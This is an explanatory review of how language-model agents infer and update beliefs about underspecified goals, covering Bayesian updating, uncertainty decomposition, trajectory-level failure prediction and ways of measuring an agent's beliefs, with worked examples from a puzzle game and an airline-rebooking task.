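# How language-model agents form and revise beliefs about their goals from a few interactions

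## Unknown goals, evidence and beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop in which it reads observations, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies and researchers use agents to write software, search the web, serve customers and play games. Often nobody tells the agent exactly what it should achieve. A request may leave something out, or a game may come without rules, so the agent has to infer the goal from a few observations, answers, scores or error messages.

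Everything else the agent does depends on what it infers about its goal. If that inference is wrong, the agent can plan well and use its tools correctly but still deliver the wrong result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) lists irreversible mistakes among the possible consequences of acting too early on an underspecified request.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a post by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a request. The user types the request, and a program around the model, called the harness, puts it into a prompt with standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call and a note of the current directory. The model then either replies or calls a tool, for instance by issuing a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs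 the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message for the user, which may be an answer or a question. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Codex's harness sends the whole conversation with every query instead of relying on the server to remember earlier ones, and each prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the one before. Whatever the agent has learned about its goal by step 40 is therefore available at step 41 only if the prompt still contains it, or contains the evidence from which the model can work it out again. Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what happened. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe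 the same problem in agents that run in a loop and keep generating data that could matter for their next step.

### Learning from the context

This loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the model behaves differently at step 41 than at step 1 because its input contains more text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a short description of a task, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples, and then a new case to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

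The usual alternative was fine-tuning, in which developers change a model's weights by training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) formally contrasts this with in-context learning, in which a model computes a temporary memory from the data and predicts with its original weights. Fine-tuning instead writes the data into the weights, and the model then predicts with an empty context. Clearing the context therefore erases what a model learned in context but not what it learned through fine-tuning.

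*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of models given the same information either in the context or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models drew conclusions more flexibly from information in the context, with some exceptions. Fine-tuned models could reverse a relation (for example, from "A is the parent of B" to "B is the child of A") when it was part of a larger structure of knowledge.

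Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given a few examples learns a new task from scratch or recognises one it met in training. If it mostly recognises tasks, it can readily infer only the goals that training made familiar, and it may never infer an unfamiliar goal, however much evidence supports it. Whether the model's behaviour changes in line with the rules of probability is a separate empirical question.

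### Four ways a goal can be unknown

Users commonly give agents vague instructions. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, gives the example "analyze sales trends". The user may have in mind a certain period or region, a comparison with last year or with a forecast, a search for the best products, or an explanation of a recent dip. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write long research answers, distinguishes agents that ask about what is missing, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing. An agent that shows no sign of noticing has still settled on one reading of the request, and the user cannot see which alternatives it passed over.

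Other tasks come with no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must discover by playing what condition wins the level and ends it. The first level is deliberately easy so that players can learn the basic pattern without explanation. In March 2026 the Foundation reported that the leading AI systems scored below 1% on these games, but that figure is out of date. By October, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) reported that current models do well on them with an effective harness.

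A clear request can also leave the goal unknown because a fact about the person is missing. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) reuses Qiu and colleagues' flight-recommendation task, in which an assistant has to recommend the flight a user would like best. The user gives fixed weights to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant sees which flights the user picks but never sees the weights.

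Finally, an agent may learn about its objective only through rewards. For example, it might submit an answer and receive a 3, then change something and receive a 7, without being told what the number measures. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) studies this setting, and its subtitle calls language models "in-context reinforcement learners". Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

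Real tasks mix these cases. A programmer's request may be vague, she may not have stated her coding preferences, and the failing tests may serve as a kind of reward. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because each gives the agent a different kind of evidence.

| How the goal is unknown | What the agent has to find out | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | Which reading the person meant | Answers to questions, corrections |
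| Unstated win condition | Which state ends the level | What happens after each move |
| Unstated preference | How the person weighs the options | The person's choices |
| Objective visible only through rewards | What the score measures | A number after each attempt |

### The goal as a hidden state

One piece of mathematics covers all four. Write g for the goal, which is one of a set of candidates and which the agent cannot observe. Write h for the history, the sequence of actions the agent has taken and observations it has received. The agent's belief is then a probability for each candidate given the history:

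b(g) = P(g | h)

Before any evidence comes in, b(g) is the prior, the agent's starting assumption. Suppose the agent now takes an action a and observes o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief, the posterior:

b′(g) = P(o | g, h, a) × b(g) / Σ P(o | g′, h, a) × b(g′)

The likelihood, P(o | g, h, a), is how probable the observation was if g is the goal. The update multiplies each candidate's old probability by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all candidates g′ so that the new probabilities add up to one. The agent chose its action knowing only h, so that choice is not evidence about the goal, and only the observation can change the agent's belief.

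The reason for keeping a whole probability distribution comes from older work on robots. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, consider a robot with unreliable wheels and sensors in an office building whose corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to what it currently sees will do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Some randomness helps it get out of loops, but to act well it needs a memory of what it has done and seen. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that remembering only the most probable location is not enough, because a robot should act differently when it is lost, for example by reading a sign or asking for directions. It therefore needs to represent how uncertain it is, which it can do with a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief. If the robot computes this belief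 correctly, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that no further information about the past would help the robot act better.

The paper illustrates the updating with a robot in a row of four squares, of which the third is the goal. The robot starts with equal probability on squares 1, 2 and 4, which look identical. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for squares 1 to 4 become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the probability of square 4 rises to 0.736. The robot now has a fairly good idea of where it is, although it has only observed the absence of the goal.

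Such a problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Researchers on language-model agents use the term with a broader notion of the hidden state. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the hidden state may be a user's preference or a patient's diagnosis. The paper also divides the agent's job into choosing actions that bring in evidence and updating its beliefs on that evidence, and an agent can be bad at either.

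In the full POMDP update, unlike the formula above, the agent must first predict how the hidden state may have changed since the last observation, and only then weigh the new one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, warn that leaving out this prediction gives a wrong posterior whenever the state can change. The short formula is enough for a win condition, which stays the same for the whole level, but not for the goals of a user who changes her mind halfway through a conversation.

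### A worked example

An agent starts a level of an unfamiliar game. It sees a green square, a half-finished pattern and some scattered objects, and considers three possible goals. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to reaching the green square, 0.3 to matching the pattern and 0.1 to clearing all the objects. The agent walks to the green square, but the level does not end.

If the green square were the goal, the level would probably have ended, so the likelihood of it continuing under that hypothesis is low, say 0.05. It is above zero because the agent may have misread the grid or stopped one cell short. Under the other two hypotheses, the likelihood is 0.95 rather than 1 because a move could happen to finish the level by luck.

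| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of "level does not end" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the green square | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.07 |
| Match the pattern | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.70 |
| Clear all objects | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.23 |

The products add up to 0.41, and dividing each by 0.41 gives the last column. One failure lowered the favourite's probability from 0.6 to 0.07. But it did not separate the two remaining candidates. Before the move, matching the pattern was three times as probable as clearing the objects, and it still is, so the agent's new confidence in the pattern rests on its prior.

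Suppose the agent now completes the pattern and the level again does not end, with the same likelihoods as before (0.05 for the goal it has just tried, 0.95 for the others). The probabilities become 0.21 for the green square, 0.11 for the pattern and 0.68 for clearing the objects. The green square rises from 0.07 because the pattern, previously the most likely goal, is now much less likely. If the agent had ruled out the green square after the first failure, by giving that failure a likelihood of zero, no later evidence could have raised its probability again.

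### What "belief" refers to in a language model

Most agents do not perform these calculations explicitly. In the common ReAct design, which alternates reasoning and acting, the harness appends every action and observation to the history, and the model infers the current state from it when picking the next action (*Seeing Isn't Believing*, 2026). One reason, according to *PABU* (2026), is that although an ideal summary of the history exists in principle, in practice nobody knows the environment's dynamics or the right mapping from history to belief. The drawback of conditioning on raw text, Chattopadhayay and Halder point out, is that a language model may respond differently to two histories that support exactly the same posterior but differ in order, length or formatting. A decision maker that acted only on the posterior would respond to both in the same way.

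Some designs write down the agent's belief about the goal as text. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes a sleep coach built at Google DeepMind. One component keeps a structured record of the user's goals, motivations and barriers, and another reads that record when it talks to the user. Such a record need not contain probabilities.

Here, an agent's "belief" about its goal means how strongly it favours each candidate goal, as measured from its words, choices or internal activations. Bayes' rule is the standard for judging the measured belief. Zou and colleagues call their version an "analytical abstraction". The definition used here leaves open whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

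*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) was an early paper proposing that language models infer goals. Andreas argued that because people write for a purpose, a model that predicts the next word well must sometimes infer what the writer believes and wants, and that these inferences then shape the text it produces. He attributed beliefs and goals to the models only in the sense that a robot's mapping system or motion planner has them.

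Andreas demonstrated the mechanism with a toy encyclopedia whose authors believed one set of propositions, another set, or both sets, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labels identifying the authors. A simple classifier could then read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for authors who believed only the first set, the network produced propositions from that set 89% of the time. The network had therefore inferred something about the author from a few lines, and that inference influenced what it wrote.

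The toy world had only three possible authors, and Andreas thought the evidence from real models of the time showed only limited aspects of belief and desire in particular tasks, all of them in English. The writers he considered had also already finished their texts. An agent in a loop has to infer the purpose of a user who is still typing, or of a game designer who left no text, and it chooses much of the evidence it will see.

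## What the agent is uncertain about at each step

Suppose a traveller has asked an airline's customer-service agent to move her Friday flight earlier. The agent has looked up her booking, found a morning flight with free seats, and is about to call the rebooking tool. It could be wrong about the goal, because "earlier" might mean an earlier hour or an earlier day. It could be wrong about the current state, because it sees the airline's database only through its tools and has not checked whether the booking covers a second passenger. It may not know what its action will do, for instance whether the tool releases the old seat before securing the new one. Its observation of the number of free seats may be out of date. It may also fail to carry out its plan by entering the wrong flight number.

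Statisticians divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. More evidence could remove only the epistemic kind.

| Uncertain about | In the example | Kind | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Earlier on Friday, or on Thursday? | Epistemic, if the traveller has decided | Asking her |
| The current state | Is there a second passenger? | Epistemic | Looking it up |
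| The effect of an action | Does the tool release the old seat first? | Mixed | Reading the tool's documentation |
| The observation | Is the seat count current? | Mixed | Repeating the query |
| The agent's own execution | Will it enter the right flight number? | Mixed | Its record on similar calls |

In the mixed rows, some uncertainty remains whatever the agent does. The agent can learn from documentation what a tool normally does, but can't use it to predict a random server failure. The agent's own output is also partly random, because harnesses often sample each token from the model's probabilities instead of taking the likeliest one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats noise in a tool's output as aleatoric from the agent's position at that step. The paper adds that the agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating a query or checking a second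 source, which blurs the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers label the uncertainty in the first row differently. Lin and colleagues classify 120 papers partly by source of uncertainty, and distinguish five sources. Two are the classical kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, and three more arise with agents: unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate from earlier steps, and false agreement between several agents. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is an instruction with several valid readings, for which they recommend a clarifying question. Under the definitions above, this uncertainty is epistemic because a question can remove it. The disagreement is about what counts as evidence. More training could not teach a model which day this traveller has in mind, so someone who thinks of evidence as training data will call the ambiguity aleatoric. But the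 traveller can say which day she means, so the ambiguity is epistemic for an agent that can ask her.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) also calls ambiguity about the goal aleatoric, and measures it separately from the rest. Write a for the agent's next action, g for the goal and h for the history, as before. Entropy, H, measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. The uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

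H(a | h) = I(a; g | h) + H(a | g, h)

The first part, the mutual information, is how much the entropy of the next action would fall, on average, if the agent learned the goal. It is large when different readings call for different actions. The second part is the uncertainty that would remain. If the agent gives Friday a probability of 0.8 and Thursday 0.2, and each reading leads to a single booking, the next action has an entropy of 0.72 bits, all of it in the first part. In this method, the agent should ask the user when the first part is high and check the environment when the second part is high.

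The textbook decomposition, which Lin and colleagues also give, has the same form but uses the model's parameters in place of the goal. Its epistemic part is the mutual information, so the same mathematical term has opposite labels in the two papers. The textbook version is also hard to apply to a deployed model, which has only one set of parameters. The mutual information is then zero, and the decomposition attributes all the uncertainty to chance, including any that comes from ignorance.

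Even when the agent knows the goal, varied behaviour does not necessarily mean that it lacks knowledge. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that several actions may be equally valid at a given step. If it makes no difference whether the agent checks the fare or the seat map first, its choice may vary from run to run without harm. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models and argues for classifying uncertainty by its origins.

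### From one answer to a whole trajectory

Most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty consider one question and one answer. An agent produces a trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt at a task. In February 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed a general formula for its uncertainty. The run starts with a task specification E₀ and the user's first message O₀. At turn i the agent takes an action Aᵢ and receives an observation Oᵢ, while Eᵢ stands for the state of the environment, which includes both the record of the conversation and the database behind the tools. For a measure such as entropy, the total is

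U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [ U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ) ]

Methods for single answers usually estimate only U(A₁ | O₀), the uncertainty of the answer given the question. They leave out the uncertainty of the question itself, and no observations follow a single answer.

The first term includes uncertainty about the goal. Oh and colleagues expand this term as the uncertainty of the task plus the uncertainty of the message given the task. The agent, however, has the message and must infer the task. When uncertainty is measured as entropy, the term also equals U(O₀) + U(E₀ | O₀), the uncertainty of the message plus the uncertainty of the task given the message. If the task specification E₀ includes what the user wants, U(E₀ | O₀) is the uncertainty about her goal that remains after the agent reads her message.

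A run can have a large total and still be going well. Suppose the agent asks the traveller which day she means. It cannot predict her reply, so the reply adds uncertainty to the total. But her answer gives the agent a better basis for every later action. A run that contains the question can therefore look more uncertain at that turn and still be safer than one in which the agent silently picks a day. Oh and colleagues want a measure on which successful runs score lower, on average, than failed ones. They criticise existing multi-step methods for modelling how uncertainty spreads but not how an agent reduces it by seeking information.

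The observation terms are also hard to estimate, because the agent's model did not write the observations. Oh and colleagues examined conversations in which a second language model played the user, and found that the agent's model assigned the user's messages markedly different probabilities than the model that wrote them did.

### A misread goal followed by ten good steps

Suppose the agent reads the traveller's goal correctly with probability 0.8. It then needs ten steps, and carries out each one as intended with probability 0.98, independently of the others. If it has misread the goal, the run fails even if it carries out every step as intended.

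Execution alone: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Overall success: 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

An agent that checks only whether each step did what it intended will estimate its chance of success at 0.82. Its actual probability of failure is 0.35, of which 0.20 comes from misreading which day the traveller meant. When the agent misreads the day, every tool call may still return a success message. These messages are about equally likely whichever day the traveller meant, so by Bayes' rule even ten of them leave the agent's belief that it has the right day at 0.8. Halving the chance of a misreading would raise the overall probability of success to 0.74, slightly more than the 0.72 from halving the error rate on all ten steps.

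If a step counts as successful only when it serves what the traveller wanted, each step succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, and the steps are no longer independent. If one step has succeeded, the agent must have read the goal correctly, and the next step succeeds with probability 0.98. If one step has failed, the probability of a misread goal rises from 0.2 to 0.93, and the next step succeeds with probability 0.07. The correlation between any two steps is 0.91, solely because they depend on the same early reading of the request. Treating the steps as independent gives a probability of 0.784¹⁰ ≈ 0.09 that all ten succeed, far below the true 0.65.

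Lin and colleagues give the general relation for two steps. If the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Good calibration at every step does not guarantee a good estimate for the whole run. Suppose a run needs two steps to succeed, and a single coin flip decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step succeeds half the time, and so does the run. If the first step instead succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never does. A stated confidence of 1/2 at each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, because it matches how often the step succeeds. But the product of the two confidences is 1/4, which is the wrong estimate for the run in both cases.

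Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can overestimate or underestimate its chance of getting them all right, as the 0.82 and the 0.09 show. Overconfidence about individual steps makes the product too high, and positive correlation between steps makes it too low. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence had the larger effect in short chains of questions. They also ran agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. A step was more likely to succeed there if all the earlier ones had, and beyond the first few steps the product of the average success rates understated how often the agents were still on track.

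### UProp: separating inherited uncertainty

Correlation between steps means that part of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier decisions. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, proposed a way to measure that part. Write x for the instruction and yₜ for the agent's decision at step t. Then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ₜ₎ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the decision at step t when only the instruction is known. The first term on the right, which Duan and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty, is what remains once all the earlier decisions are also known. The sum is the extrinsic uncertainty, which the step inherits from those decisions. In the airline example, suppose the agent first searches for Friday flights with probability 0.8 or Thursday flights with probability 0.2, and the search determines its later booking.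 The booking then has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, all of it inherited. A method that measured uncertainty only at the booking step, with the search already in the context, would find none.

Computing the sum exactly would mean exploring every branch of every possible run, so UProp estimates it from samples. At each step until the run ends, the model generates ten candidate decisions and the agent follows one of them. UProp produces ten runs this way. To estimate the inherited part, Duan and colleagues use simple string matching to measure how much the candidates at an earlier step differ from the one the agent followed. This assumes that similar decisions lead to similar continuations. They also adjust for length, because the sum would otherwise make longer runs look more uncertain.

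UProp was tested on five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, and measured by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp averaged 0.771, against 0.748 for the best simple method, which averages the entropy of each step. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several searches to answer, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. The simple method did better in two of the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

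Removing inherited uncertainty from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model. Removing intrinsic uncertainty lowered it by 0.011 to 0.074. Intrinsic uncertainty made up most of the total in the first few steps, but inherited uncertainty grew and made up most of it later. Some of that growth comes from the formula, which adds another term to the sum for each further step.

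UProp can still miss a misread goal. It takes the instruction x as given, so it detects an ambiguity only if the model's samples differ. If the model reads "earlier" as Friday morning in all ten samples, UProp finds no uncertainty in the first decision and passes none on to later ones, even if the traveller meant Thursday. UProp also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine the environment's response, which rules out unreliable observations.

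*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses UProp together with SAUP, another 2025 method, which gives more weight to uncertainty at steps where the situation makes it matter more. Such methods also face a practical obstacle, because they need repeated samples, token probabilities or labelled runs, which developers who can access a model only through a company's interface typically lack.

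### Tests of trajectory-level scores

A trajectory-level score is a single number meant to predict whether a whole run will succeed. In their February study, Oh and colleagues tested three such scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with a simulated user. Two averaged the uncertainty in the agent's token probabilities, and the third used the agent's stated confidence. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. On telecom tasks, uncertainty in the later part of the run fell more sharply in failed runs than in successful ones. This could happen if the agents had settled on a wrong reading, but the study did not establish the cause.

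In August, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) made a larger comparison in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. They ran five models, including gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, on 478 tasks from the retail, airline and telecom parts of τ²-bench and from BFCL-v4, a benchmark of tool use. Each model attempted every task once with its most likely output and three more times with some randomness. They tested how well the scores predicted whether the first attempt succeeded.

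| Basis of the score | Extra work | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between runs on actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and a text comparison | 0.603 |
| Second model's judgment that runs had the same outcome | Three more runs and three judgments | 0.686 |

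These means overstate every method's performance, because they use the best score of each type for each combination of model and dataset. Scores based on token probabilities depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined them across turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging one such score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first turn gave 0.228, far worse than guessing.

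Bouchard and Chauhan also tested several weightings modelled on SAUP, which gave more weight to late steps, for example, or to steps that had drifted from the task. None of them beat the best simple way of combining turns in any of the 15 combinations of model and τ²-bench domain. That comparison is demanding because the best simple rule was picked afterwards for each combination. But the strongest weighting also averaged only 0.434, against 0.53 for simply using the probability of the last turn's action everywhere. Bouchard and Chauhan caution that their adaptations are not evidence for or against SAUP itself, because their records lacked the separate reasoning text and the labels that it requires. They did not test UProp. The intervals around many individual results are also wide, since there were only 50 airline tasks.

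Another study from August supports passing uncertainty from step to step. RUPA, the method in *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), represents a run as a graph, links steps that repeat, continue or respond to one another, and passes uncertainty along those links. The paper tests RUPA with six models on τ²-bench, on tasks in a computer terminal and on GAIA, a set of complex questions that require tools. With Qwen3.5-27B, RUPA averaged an AUROC of 0.656, against 0.595 for SAUP, 0.588 for UProp and 0.559 for plain entropy. With Gemma4-26B, the figures were 0.780, 0.761, 0.721 and 0.711, in the same order.

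The two August studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with two simple scores, whereas Bouchard and Chauhan allowed several simple rules to compete. RUPA also uses signs of trouble other than the model's uncertainty, such as failed tool calls, empty results and how closely a step resembles the original task. Checking resemblance may catch an agent that has drifted from the task, but a search for Friday flights resembles the traveller's request whether or not she meant Friday.

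A confidence score also has to be accurate when someone might act on it. Lin and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. The average probability was 0.17 below the actual success rate at the first step and 0.32 above it at the sixth. Pooling all steps partly hid these errors because they were in opposite directions and cancelled. When Lin and colleagues applied a single correction to all steps, the pooled calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, but the overconfidence at late steps barely changed.

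When the test was repeated with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model answered more questions correctly but was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early in the run and 0.61 late in it. The late figure is based on only 13 measurements.

Simple summaries of uncertainty over a run have done reasonably well elsewhere. In September, *GRUET* (2026) reported that uncertainty at the beginning or end of a run, or its highest values, helps separate correct from incorrect attempts to fix software bugs. In October, *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) combined 14 measures of uncertainty over completed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for a Gemma model and 0.71 for a Qwen model. Acting on a false alarm can do harm, since intervening at a random step of a run that would have succeeded lowered its score by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32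 for Qwen.

Part of the measured accuracy may also come from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) explains that when researchers pool runs from many tasks, a predictor can earn a high AUROC by giving every run of a difficult task a high failure score, even if it cannot distinguish good runs from bad runs of the same task. Similarly, a predictor could learn that vague requests like the traveller's often go wrong without being able to tell whether the agent has picked the right day this time.

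## How researchers measure what an agent believes

A score that predicts whether a run will fail does not show which goal the agent believed it had. In the worked example of the puzzle game, Bayes' rule gave probabilities of 0.07 for the green square, 0.70 for the pattern and 0.23 for the objects after the agent's first failure. To find the agent's own probabilities, researchers can ask the agent, read them from its token probabilities or activations, infer them from its moves, or look for them in its written reasoning. These methods can give different answers for the same model in the same situation.

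### Asking for a probability

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models a patient's profile and asked them to reason and then state the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also uses a longer format, in which the model gives five estimates and a weight for each. Asking a model for a probability works with any model, including those that don't expose token probabilities, and *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) lists another advantage, which is that the model can reason before answering.

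Asking an agent for probabilities reveals more about its beliefs than asking it to choose many times. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to pick one destination airport produced only two destinations, while a single request for a distribution produced 35. Repeated choices mostly show the model's top answer, because an agent that gives one answer a probability of 0.7 might choose it every time.

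A stated probability can also change when the evidence has not. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models, with 2 to 12 billion weights, for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then asked again in a fresh context that also gave the costs of a wrong decision. The costs are not evidence about the student, so the probability should stay the same. But the models' answers vary from one sample to the next, so some gap will appear even if the costs have no effect. The expected size of that gap is

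floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of the answers given with the costs, and σ_A is the spread of the answers given without them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues averaged the answers given without costs in groups of five. If both spreads were 0.10, an average gap of about 0.09 would appear by chance. After allowing for this noise, they found that mentioning costs moved the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 when the models answered without reasoning.

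Larger models can give steadier estimates when the instructions change. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models that their estimates would be scored by squared error, which rewards an honest answer. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's much more. If a model is consistent, its probability that a patient is ill should also equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each possible value of that fact is. None of the models followed this rule reliably, and they typically broke it by much more than a statistical baseline did.

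### Reading token probabilities

Researchers can also force a choice between a few short answers and read the model's probability for each one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this in an animal-guessing game. The model is asked whether each candidate animal fits all the earlier questions and answers, and it must reply "Yes" or "No". The candidate's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The method drops candidates that score below 0.2 and scales the remaining scores so that they add up to one.

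In the puzzle game, scores of 0.9 for the pattern, 0.3 for the objects and 0.1 for the green square would become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The scaling adds no prior, so two goals that fit the evidence equally well get the same probability, even if one was far less plausible at the start.

Token probabilities are easy to misread. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes two technical problems. Some models split "23" into the tokens "2" and "3", so researchers have to multiply two probabilities and avoid counting the start of "20" as the answer "2". The interface also returned only the five most likely tokens, and the study excluded cases in which the valid answers among them had a total probability below 0.90. When researchers score whole sentences, multiplying token probabilities penalises longer ones, so a goal could look less likely merely because its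 description has more words.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) cautions that when a model reasons in writing, its first-token confidence does not measure the probability of the answer it gives after reasoning. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) therefore also has the model write two to four sentences of reasoning before the forced choice. The result is the probability of "Yes" given that particular reasoning, and it might have been different with another sample of reasoning.

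Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probabilities depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases in each of three subject areas. For each case, they sampled five passages of reasoning from the model, then five numerical answers after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which passage preceded them. A probability measured in one run may therefore differ from the one the model gives in the next.

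Token probabilities and the probabilities a model states can support the same conclusions. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for Llama-3.3-70B on 191 difficult science questions and found similar trends, though the token probabilities varied more.

### Probing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations. Andreas used one to recover the type of author from his small network. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compares probes of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B with the models' own reports in games with hidden information.

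Sobotka and colleagues studied a model playing three games. In one, it repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The others were a form of poker with 20 cards and The Chameleon, in which one player does not know a secret word and tries to blend in with those who do. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it chose an action. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, and separately asked the model for the same fact.

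The probes were more accurate than the reports in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. An ordinary linear probe did not suit that task, so Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the activations aligned with the model's representation of each candidate word.

Accuracy fell when the model had to combine several inferences. Sobotka and colleagues told it that its opponent was one of two types and varied how it could tell them apart:

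| Inferences needed | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| One | Estimate how often the opponent chose each action and compare this with two stated strategies |
| Two | Do the same separately for "blue" and "red" rounds, then combine the results |
| Three | Work out each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, estimate the opponent's strategy, then match them |

When the answer required one inference, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. With two inferences, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it was sometimes close to chance. Yet Sobotka and colleagues could decode both the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium when they tested each alone. An agent in an unfamiliar game has to make a similar chain of inferences if it must learn what a switch does before it can tell what a failed attempt implies about the goal.

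The study also reports a bias towards the first and latest observations. After many rounds, probes on Llama 3.1 70B learned to decode the opponent's first and latest actions fastest and those in the middle slowest. The order should not matter, because the opponent's strategy was fixed and the model needed only the number of times the opponent had chosen each action. However, the result shows only how easily each action can be recovered from the activations, not how much weight it had in the model's belief about the opponent.

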